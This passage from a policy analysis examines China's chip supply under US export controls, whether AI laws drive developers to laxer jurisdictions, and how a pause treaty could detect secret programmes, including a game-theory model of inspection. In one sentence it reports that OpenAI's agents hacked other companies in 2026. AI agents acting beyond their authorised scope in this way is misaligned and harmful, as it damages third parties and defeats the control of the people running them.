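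Market share is also a poor measure of chip manufacturing in China, because a Chinese company's chip may contain foreign memory or come from a factory abroad. The November 2026 rule makes production abroad harder by leaving foreign factories fewer ways to make advanced chips for designers that the United States has not approved. Shipment counts also leave out the yield, which is the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. SMIC doesn't publish yields for its most advanced chips, so outsiders can't easily tell how many wafers Huawei's growth required.

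Lithography remains the clearest limit on China's chip industry. According to CSIS's paper on localization, the controls have so far kept Chinese factories from getting past the 7-nanometre generation of chips. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits, and Nvidia's H200 belongs to a 4-nanometre generation. Zhejiang province aims to make chips at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years. A team that included former ASML engineers has reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML models.

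A working prototype can be years away from mass production. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers only began mass production with EUV about 12 years later. China could be faster because its engineers know that the method works and have examples to copy. But they would have to replace ASML's specialised suppliers and build machines that run reliably for years.

China's total AI compute is much less certain than its chip sales. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 10 per cent of the American total. Chinese owners have become more secretive about their data centres, possibly because some contain smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its own database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of IDC's estimate of China's total. An estimate scaled up from such a sample could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

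If the 10 per cent figure is right, China's compute would have to multiply each year by a factor 1.58 times America's to catch up in five years. If American compute doubled every year, Chinese compute would have to more than triple. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the year to June 2026, although later chips may also be faster, which would add to the growth in compute.

### Has scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient?

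The usual example is DeepSeek. The company reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. That was unusually little computing for a model of its quality. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to get around the slow connections between H800s, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with American rules. The restriction clearly influenced what these researchers worked on.

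Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, make a similar argument about Tencent, which used H20 chips for its Hunyuan-Large model. They conclude that better software and modelling techniques had eroded the advantage the United States had gained from hardware controls.

Both examples involve Nvidia chips that American rules allowed at the time of sale. They show that Chinese engineers can get a lot out of slightly or even much weaker chips, but not how well the same engineers would do without Nvidia chips.

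It is also hard to know whether Chinese developers would have been less inventive with more chips. American companies look for efficient training methods too, since using less compute per model lets them train a larger one on the same hardware. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of its American rival's compute and finds a way to train the same model with half as much. It can now do what would previously have taken a fifth of the rival's compute. But if it publishes the method and the rival adopts it, its effective share returns to a tenth. Efficiency offsets a shortage of chips for long only if the laboratory keeps its methods secret or keeps finding new ones faster than its rivals.

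DeepSeek's own statements suggest it would rather have had the chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. An admission that a new product is weaker in some way is fairly good evidence, although a company might exaggerate its difficulties to make its results look more impressive.

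Shortages have also pushed researchers towards much less promising hardware. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* tested whether an old Nvidia card built for mining cryptocurrency could run AI models, partly to relieve the shortage in China. Such work would have little value to anyone who could buy a modern chip.

Moonshot credited Kimi K3's gains to its model architecture and training procedure, which fits the claim that Chinese laboratories have become more efficient. That doesn't show that a chip shortage was the reason, and copying American models may also have saved them compute. The controls probably steered Chinese researchers towards efficiency, but there is no good evidence that the gains made up for the chips they lost.

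### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Some of the compute that the controls were supposed to deny to China has reached Chinese companies. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those chips were as fast as the H100, 140,000 of them would match the computing speed of more than 900,000 H20s. The range is too wide to calculate leakage precisely.

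It is simpler for a Chinese company to rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, since no chip has to enter China. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions on physical shipments this way.

The rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's calculating speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been 2.7 times the limit. A company that rented just under the limit could still complete a training run as large as V3's in about five months, but training a much larger model would take too long.

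A Chinese company could also rent less than the limit from each of many separate data centres. Serving customers is easy to divide among sites, but training a single large model needs thousands of closely connected chips, so the rule is likely to restrict the training of frontier models more than their use. It is too early to measure the effect, because operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

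Rented compute, smuggled chips and domestic chips all weaken the controls, but they leave the United States with different amounts of leverage. Data centre owners can see who rents their chips, and the American government can restrict rentals later, as it now has. It can't control smuggled chips, but Chinese buyers still depend on Nvidia to design the next generation. Chips designed and made in China remove that dependence too. Restricting rentals reduces China's compute today, but it also sends more customers to Huawei, as the original chip ban did.

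### What fewer chips mean for AI capability

The controls have limited China's chip supply in the short run. American chip exports fell, Chinese factories are still limited to an older generation of technology, and Huawei has so far replaced only part of what Nvidia used to sell. China would almost certainly have more AI compute today if its companies had been free to buy all the chips they could afford.

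The effect on AI models is harder to see. If China has a tenth of America's compute and its models are only about four to eight months behind, chips can't be the only thing that matters. Diffusion from American laboratories, including distillation, partly explains why the gap is so small. Smuggled and rented chips help too, and a laboratory can concentrate a small national supply on one important training run. The controls may still have widened the gap.

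Chips may matter more from now on. A company that uses AI agents to do research needs compute for every agent it runs, so ten times as many chips could mean roughly ten times as many automated researchers. Distillation can give a company some of another model's abilities, but the company still needs a data centre to run the model it trains. If AI research becomes largely automated while China is still short of chips, the export controls could have their greatest effect on AI capability years after they began.

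The critics' case is strongest on long-term chip supply. Chinese suppliers responded to earlier controls by patenting more, the domestic share of equipment sales is rising, and China is trying to make its own EUV machines. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, September 2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

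Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, by contrast complained repeatedly that the controls forced the company to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. That implies that selling China good American chips would slow the development of China's own chips by keeping customers loyal to Nvidia. The events of 2026 give this idea little support. The United States allowed sales of the H200, but the Chinese government told companies to avoid it. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in its last quarter of shipments, so some customers wanted American chips, but Beijing now has its own reasons to protect Huawei from competition.

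Lifting the controls would immediately give Chinese laboratories more compute, but it might not persuade China to give up its own chip industry. Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to defend than controls on finished chips, because they slow that industry's growth, while controls on finished chips send it customers. But controls on machines also depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sold China far more equipment after American restrictions began.

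## Licensing and AI law: do companies move to laxer jurisdictions?

The usual objection to licensing rules and AI safety laws is that the companies they bind will leave. Economists and lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that the stricter of two sets of rules doesn't apply to it.

### What the companies predicted

The best-documented predictions concern SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against uses such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and developing biological weapons. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI also repeated Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not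 release models in California". Fortune (2024) reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz expected a "chilling effect" on AI investment. OpenAI had already made a similar threat in Europe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that the company might leave the European Union if the EU's AI rules were too strict.

Wiener called the exodus claim a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), because the bill covered any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. He also complained that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill" (PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). He answered the concern that companies would move their engineers or incorporate elsewhere, but not Lofgren's other possibility, that they would stop selling their models in California.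 A company could have escaped the bill that way, though it would have lost its Californian customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so companies' responses to it were never tested.

In a submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's advantages. Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so American companies would face burdens that their Chinese competitors avoid. Lehane counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year and asked for federal protection from state rules on the security of frontier models.

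This second argument could be right even if no company moves. If Chinese companies gain customers because American ones carry a heavier legal burden, work shifts to China without any American laboratory moving. Evidence that companies haven't left California therefore doesn't refute Lehane's argument.

### What can move, and what holds it in place

| What might move | What ties it down | What moving it would escape |
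|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Investors, staff, government contracts | Laws that apply only to companies based there |
| Researchers | Colleagues, pay, visas, families | Laws about research done there |
| Training runs | Thousands of closely linked chips | Laws about training done there |
| Data centres | Electricity, land, construction time, chip export licences | Laws about local computing or energy use |
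| Product launches | Customers | Laws about sales, at the cost of the market |

Training runs are easier to move than researchers. A company with data centres in two countries can start its next run in the other one without relocating its staff. Researchers are harder to move because they want to be near each other. OpenAI's letter described California as home to many of the industry's leading developers and researchers, which is a reason for a company to stay even if it dislikes the law.

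Companies have less reason to move when a law applies to sales than when it applies to where the work happens. Suppose a licence costs a company $50 million a year. If the company needs it only for training inside one state, it can train elsewhere and keep all its customers. If it needs the licence to sell in that state, where it earns $2 billion a year, it would have to give up that revenue to save $50 million.

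A law on sales doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only for its own research. Pacing rules have to cover such work, so they give companies a stronger reason to move it to another jurisdiction. Most AI laws passed so far require disclosure and testing, which cost companies far less than slowing down would. Companies' acceptance of these laws is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a pause.

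Local limits on data centres move construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of the electricity and land they use, and developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Singapore's limit wasn't about AI safety, but the case shows how easily data centres can go next door when a rule covers only one small place. The Gulf states attract data centres with cheap power and government money. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a large one in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, but it depends on American export licences for its chips, so the United States keeps some control over what happens there.

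A British case is less clear. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's National AI Fund Proposal and a Reported UK Investment Pause* cites reports that OpenAI paused a major data centre investment in the UK over "regulatory friction". Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and the phrase could as easily refer to planning permission or grid connections. The article interprets the pause as a bargaining move. That is a good reason to be careful with such announcements, since a company that wants a rule changed gains by saying the rule is driving it away.

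### Europe: late products, but no exodus

Europe has the strictest general AI law, and companies release some products there late. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, a total of 68 delays and non-releases.

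Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, according to Euronews (2026). Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of the regulatory delays to the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's privacy law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed anything. The delays are therefore weaker support than they first appear for Lofgren's warning that companies would withhold models. The finding fits the British figure, since the UK kept the privacy law when it left the EU but never adopted the AI Act. It also fits Claude 3 Opus, which reached Europe before the Act came into force. Apple blamed another law, the Digital Markets Act, when it held back its AI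 features in 2024, but Taylor Wessing (2024) found the connection unclear and wondered whether the company had strategic reasons.

The study provides limited evidence about the AI Act because its data end in May 2026. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, on 2 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

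Even so, leaving Europe would usually cost a company more than staying. A large company that earns more than 3 per cent of its revenue there would lose more in sales in one year by withdrawing than it would pay in the biggest single fine. Repeated fines, or an order to redesign a model at great expense, would raise the cost of staying.

A late launch in Europe also doesn't in itself shift development to less careful actors, which is the leakage the objection is about. Europeans had to wait for Claude 3 Opus that spring, but the delay didn't change when or how Anthropic trained it. The delay could increase danger only if customers turned to a less careful developer while they waited, and a dataset of four American companies can't show whether they did.

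Fear that developers will leave may already have influenced EU law. The EU has postponed its requirements for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the extension gives organisations more time while the Commission finishes its guidance. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that critics accuse Europe of giving in to lobbyists, while others think it is trying not to drive developers elsewhere. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers, did not change.

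### California and New York after the laws passed

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law took effect in January 2026, and no frontier developer is known to have left California because of it.

OpenAI went in the opposite direction from its forecast. OpenAI (2025) urged California to align its rules with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the company had just said it would sign. PYMNTS called this a turnaround, since OpenAI had earlier lobbied to weaken the code and now wanted it to be a model for other places. In August 2026, after its agents had hacked other companies, OpenAI asked California to add to the state's rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more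 regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that Congress can later turn into a national standard. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* contrasts this with the industry's earlier warnings that state rules might encourage companies to develop AI elsewhere.

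This record counts against OpenAI's 2024 letter but doesn't refute it, because SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53, whose fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company that spends billions. One report from when SB 1047 was pending, The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about the bill. If that is true, OpenAI postponed an expansion rather than leaving.

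New York's RAISE Act can't provide much evidence yet, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its requirements don't begin until January 2027. Like SB 53, it focuses on safety plans and incident reports, so even if no companies left in the first year, that would be weak evidence about how they would respond to a true licensing rule.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

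The closest thing to such a rule in practice was imposed without a new law. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company shut down both models for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the outage lasted 18 days, while Parekh reported twenty.

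A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the technique had uncovered only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 gradually, but the government had at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations, according to MLex (2026).

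Lutnick relied on export law, using what officials call an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs, and that the government had previously used these letters to block chip sales to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. The first is a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

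Neither provision seems to cover a chatbot. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users never see its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights stay on American servers and users abroad get only access to the model. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can use that access to distil the model. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because export law doesn't treat ordinary compiled software as a deemed export even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

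The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, so it can provide evidence on whether customers move, but not on whether development moves.

Some people expected companies to move to laxer jurisdictions. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, launched its GLM-5.2 model a day after the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 models, and its founder drew attention to how open it was (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that Washington could cut off projects that depended on American models (Martindale, 2026, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) called the ban "a great move for China".

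The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send work to many companies' models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* counted 30 weeks in first place for Chinese models up to 22 November, so their lead began in late April, more than six weeks before the order. Among American companies on the platform, Chinese models had handled at least 30 per cent of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) every week since early February, with a peak of 46 per cent (Park, in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*, citing CNBC). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that their share was about 60 per cent by late July, and that one estimate put it at 63 per cent in the first week of that month.

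That jump is the best evidence that the shutdown drove some customers to Chinese models, but it isn't very good evidence. The figures come from different analysts, the share had been climbing steeply for months, and Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) also attributes the models' popularity in the United States to affordability and efficiency.

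OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market because it excludes what customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Spending data suggest a much slower shift towards open and Chinese models. Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI, uses payments to platforms like OpenRouter as a rough measure of interest in these models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share of AI-buying firms paying for such platforms rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 5.8 per cent in June, or about a quarter of a point a month. In July it rose another 0.3 points. Anthropic gained more business customers than any rival that month, reaching 43.5 per cent of American businesses (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*).

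One reason for the calm is that few customers depended on the missing models. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Fable 5 made up 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. The company's other models kept running, and when Fable 5 disappeared, Willison (2026) received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. Most of the displaced work probably went to another Anthropic model. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, wasn't freely available as a substitute because, DW reported, the government had asked the company to limit it to vetted partners.

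Some firms did permanently switch part of their work to Chinese models that summer. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the legal technology company Harvey built one on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters cited cost and specialisation, while Harvey claimed better results on legal work. Neither gave the shutdown as a reason. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which includes data from after August, still found that only a small segment of businesses used open models.

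Ramp's figures cover American businesses, but the order was about foreigners, who have more reason to worry that it will happen again. A German bank that decides in June to avoid American models might take a year to switch. Eighteen days was also short enough for customers to wait out, but a licensing rule that kept the best models off the market for six months would be much harder to wait out.

### Who escapes a licensing rule

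A licence can also favour the wrong developers without causing any to relocate. If compliance costs roughly the same for everyone, it burdens small companies most. A team of lawyers and safety testers that costs $10 million a year adds 1 per cent to the budget of a developer spending $1 billion and 20 per cent to that of one spending $50 million. These figures are illustrative, since companies rarely publish what they spend on compliance. Legislators usually respond by exempting small developers.

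A revenue threshold can exempt capable developers. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Nolan reports that DeepSeek's revenue was $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about $120 million a year. Unless regulators also counted its affiliates' income, DeepSeek, one of China's leading laboratories, would be exempt from those duties. A threshold based on a model's abilities would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied to it.

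The cost of complying also depends on how careful a company already is. A developer that tests its models thoroughly has little extra to do when testing becomes compulsory, while one that skips the tests has to start paying for them. A testing requirement therefore narrows the gap between careful and careless developers, as long as it applies to both. A pause, by contrast, sets the careful developer back just as much as the careless one.

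Abiri goes further, arguing that well-designed rules speed up innovation and attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites is about environmental law, including a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that the moderate costs of a disclosure law are not a great concern, but it is less relevant to a rule that makes a company wait while its competitors release new models. If investment flows towards regulated markets, this may just be because rich countries have both more investors and more rules.

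Licensing could also penalise caution if officials can punish a company for setting conditions on its technology. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser thinks an outside observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part in the June order, though his argument doesn't depend on it. He wants Congress to create a review agency that would apply the same process to every developer and have milder remedies than a shutdown. Without one, he warns, a rival's unchecked claim can get a company's product taken off the market.

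Open-weight models are the biggest gap in these laws. American export rules exempt widely published software, so a company may need a licence for a model it keeps on its own servers but not for one it gives away. Nobody can recall a published model, and when firms run it themselves, regulators enforcing a law on sales have no seller to act against.

The main reply is that a large market's rules spread to other places, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". A frontier developer trains one model for the whole world. Once it has tested that model for European regulators, it gains nothing by skipping the tests elsewhere and may even want its competitors to face the same requirement, as OpenAI did when it asked California to follow the European code. The effect has limits, since Meta has released some products late in Europe or not at all. A company can keep a product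 out of Europe when the rules concern how it handles Europeans' data, but to train a safe model for one continent and a dangerous one for another, it would have to pay for both.

Chinese developers have this incentive only to the extent that they want to sell in the regulated market, and some do. Nolan reports that Moonshot was negotiating for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi K3 in return for up to 30 per cent of the revenue. A government could require those cloud companies to host only models that had passed its tests. Moonshot would then have to comply or lose the income, although the requirement would not cover firms that run the model on their own machines.

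## Secret AI programmes under a ban or a treaty

A licensing rule lets developers keep working openly, but critics of bans and treaties say that these would stop everyone who works openly and leave only those willing to work in secret. Outsiders couldn't test a secret programme's models, its staff couldn't safely report an accident, and its leaders would have shown that they were willing to break rules. If so, premises 2 and 3 of the objection are true together, because secrecy selects for less careful developers.

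How likely this is depends on who is hiding and from whom.

### Governments, companies and small groups

A government that cheats on a treaty is the hardest case because it can pay for its own data centres, classify the work and punish anyone who talks about it. Anthropic warned in a June 2026 essay that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. Anthropic added that cheating is very tempting because whoever continues during a pause may take the lead, according to 龙, in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*.

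A company has much more trouble hiding work from its own government, which can demand records and question employees. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all the compute it uses and for what purpose. They concede that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think that with further measures auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies were under strong pressure to mislead them. In their example, pacing cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. With that error, the true figure could be 26 per cent, which would still be a large slowdown. Audits don't help if the government itself wants the work to continue, for instance in a military laboratory, but that is a case of a state cheating.

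A small group without a data centre can't train a frontier model. The largest training runs now take around 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would need about 500 years to complete one.

Such a group can only modify open-weight models that others have published, and a ban can stop companies from publishing stronger ones. In an open race, the same group gets a better free model every few months.

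### What gives a large programme away

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, and predicts that AI systems will rely on it more as they become more capable. Governments could follow chips from the factory to the data centre and then check how their owners use them. Most chips are also easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in data centres large enough for countries to declare.

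Large AI data centres use a lot of electricity and are visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures of a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis with the companies' announcements. The two didn't always match, so official timelines and permits are not enough by themselves to track construction. Satellite pictures can show that a building exists and roughly how fast it is growing, but not what the chips inside are computing.

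Inspectors on site can learn more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who could question staff and examine both records and hardware. That is plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but inspecting those sites wouldn't tell them whether there are others.

Monitoring equipment could do part of the inspectors' work. According to the working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, engineers could fit such equipment to existing AI hardware, in principle using off-the-shelf parts, without confidential data leaving the building. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure the equipment was installed correctly.

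No complete verification system is ready to use. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Harack (2025) adds in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some uses of AI may remain impossible to verify for political reasons, especially AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

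A secret programme could also be exposed through the people it employs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Intelligence agencies could notice if many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs at once, and anyone who joined the programme might reveal it.

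Large programmes will probably become harder to detect. The stock of chips that inspectors would have to find grows every year, and nobody knows how many smuggled chips China already has. If China builds its own supply chain, other countries will also no longer be able to count chips as they leave a few well-known factories. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments realise what is at stake.

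### How a compute threshold ages

Better algorithms also make detection harder, because a dangerous programme then needs fewer chips. Many laws and treaty proposals apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, and eventually it falls below the threshold.

Some capable models already fall below a training threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made similar remarks and said these models included some that had advanced the frontier.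 He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three times. The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The chip counts assume a three-month training run on H100s at 40 per cent of full speed.

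| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, sixfold gains | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| H100s, sixfold gains | 32,000 | 5,300 | 890 | 150 |
| Operations, threefold gains | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| H100s, threefold gains | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |

At the faster rate of progress, a programme that fills a huge data centre today would need about 150 chips three years from now. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only about 15 months of progress.

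backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that it concerns most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have taken more than 10^26 operations. A treaty might also slow the decline in the table. The estimates describe an industry that spends enormous amounts of compute on experiments, and a secret programme with few chips could run far fewer of them. But averages hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

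Regulators could measure something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More efficient algorithms lower the loss, so a limit based on it doesn't become outdated in the way a compute limit does. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code. Inspectors also can't measure the loss of a model they don't know about, so this measure wouldn't help them find hidden models.

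### A treaty as a game

Even a treaty with imperfect inspections can work if countries expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. Gan also considers a treaty in the two-country scenario described earlier. Both countries agree to pause for 36 months, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly continue.

Gan gives each country 1 unit of value for surviving and 4 more for controlling the most powerful AI, which they share equally if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one continues and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other results follow in the same way:

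| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country continues | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, each country does better by continuing development, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although a joint pause would give each 2.5.

If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0, as in an open race. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. When the chance of timely discovery is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than the 2.5 from complying once q exceeds about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain of catching it.

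They do need to be quick. "In time" means before the follower catches up with the paused leader, which takes 12 months at the start of the pause. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they find it within w months is:

Chance of timely discovery = 1 − e^(−mw)

For a 32 per cent chance of discovery within 12 months, m must be about 0.032, which means one discovery every 31 months on average. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times m, or 0.86 at this level. Both countries would pay for this monitoring, because a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race.

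But the window shrinks, because both countries' compute keeps growing while their models do not improve. A follower that started cheating after 12 months would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after 24 months would need only 5.7. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. At month 18.9, the window falls to 6.9 months and the necessary monitoring costs 1.5, the whole benefit of cooperating. After that, neither country would agree to pay for enough monitoring.

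If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8. From then on, the planned restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. A country that needed two months to react by restarting its programme could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

In the model, deterring a country from cheating is much easier than catching one that cheats. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times the value of cooperation. A treaty with only the minimum monitoring could deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it would offer little protection against one that wants control of AI much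 more than its rival realises.

### Why near-equal rivals have less time

A follower that relies less on copying catches up with a paused leader sooner, so inspectors have less time to discover that it is cheating. Gan varies how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion while keeping it six months behind:

| Follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Agreement can hold until |
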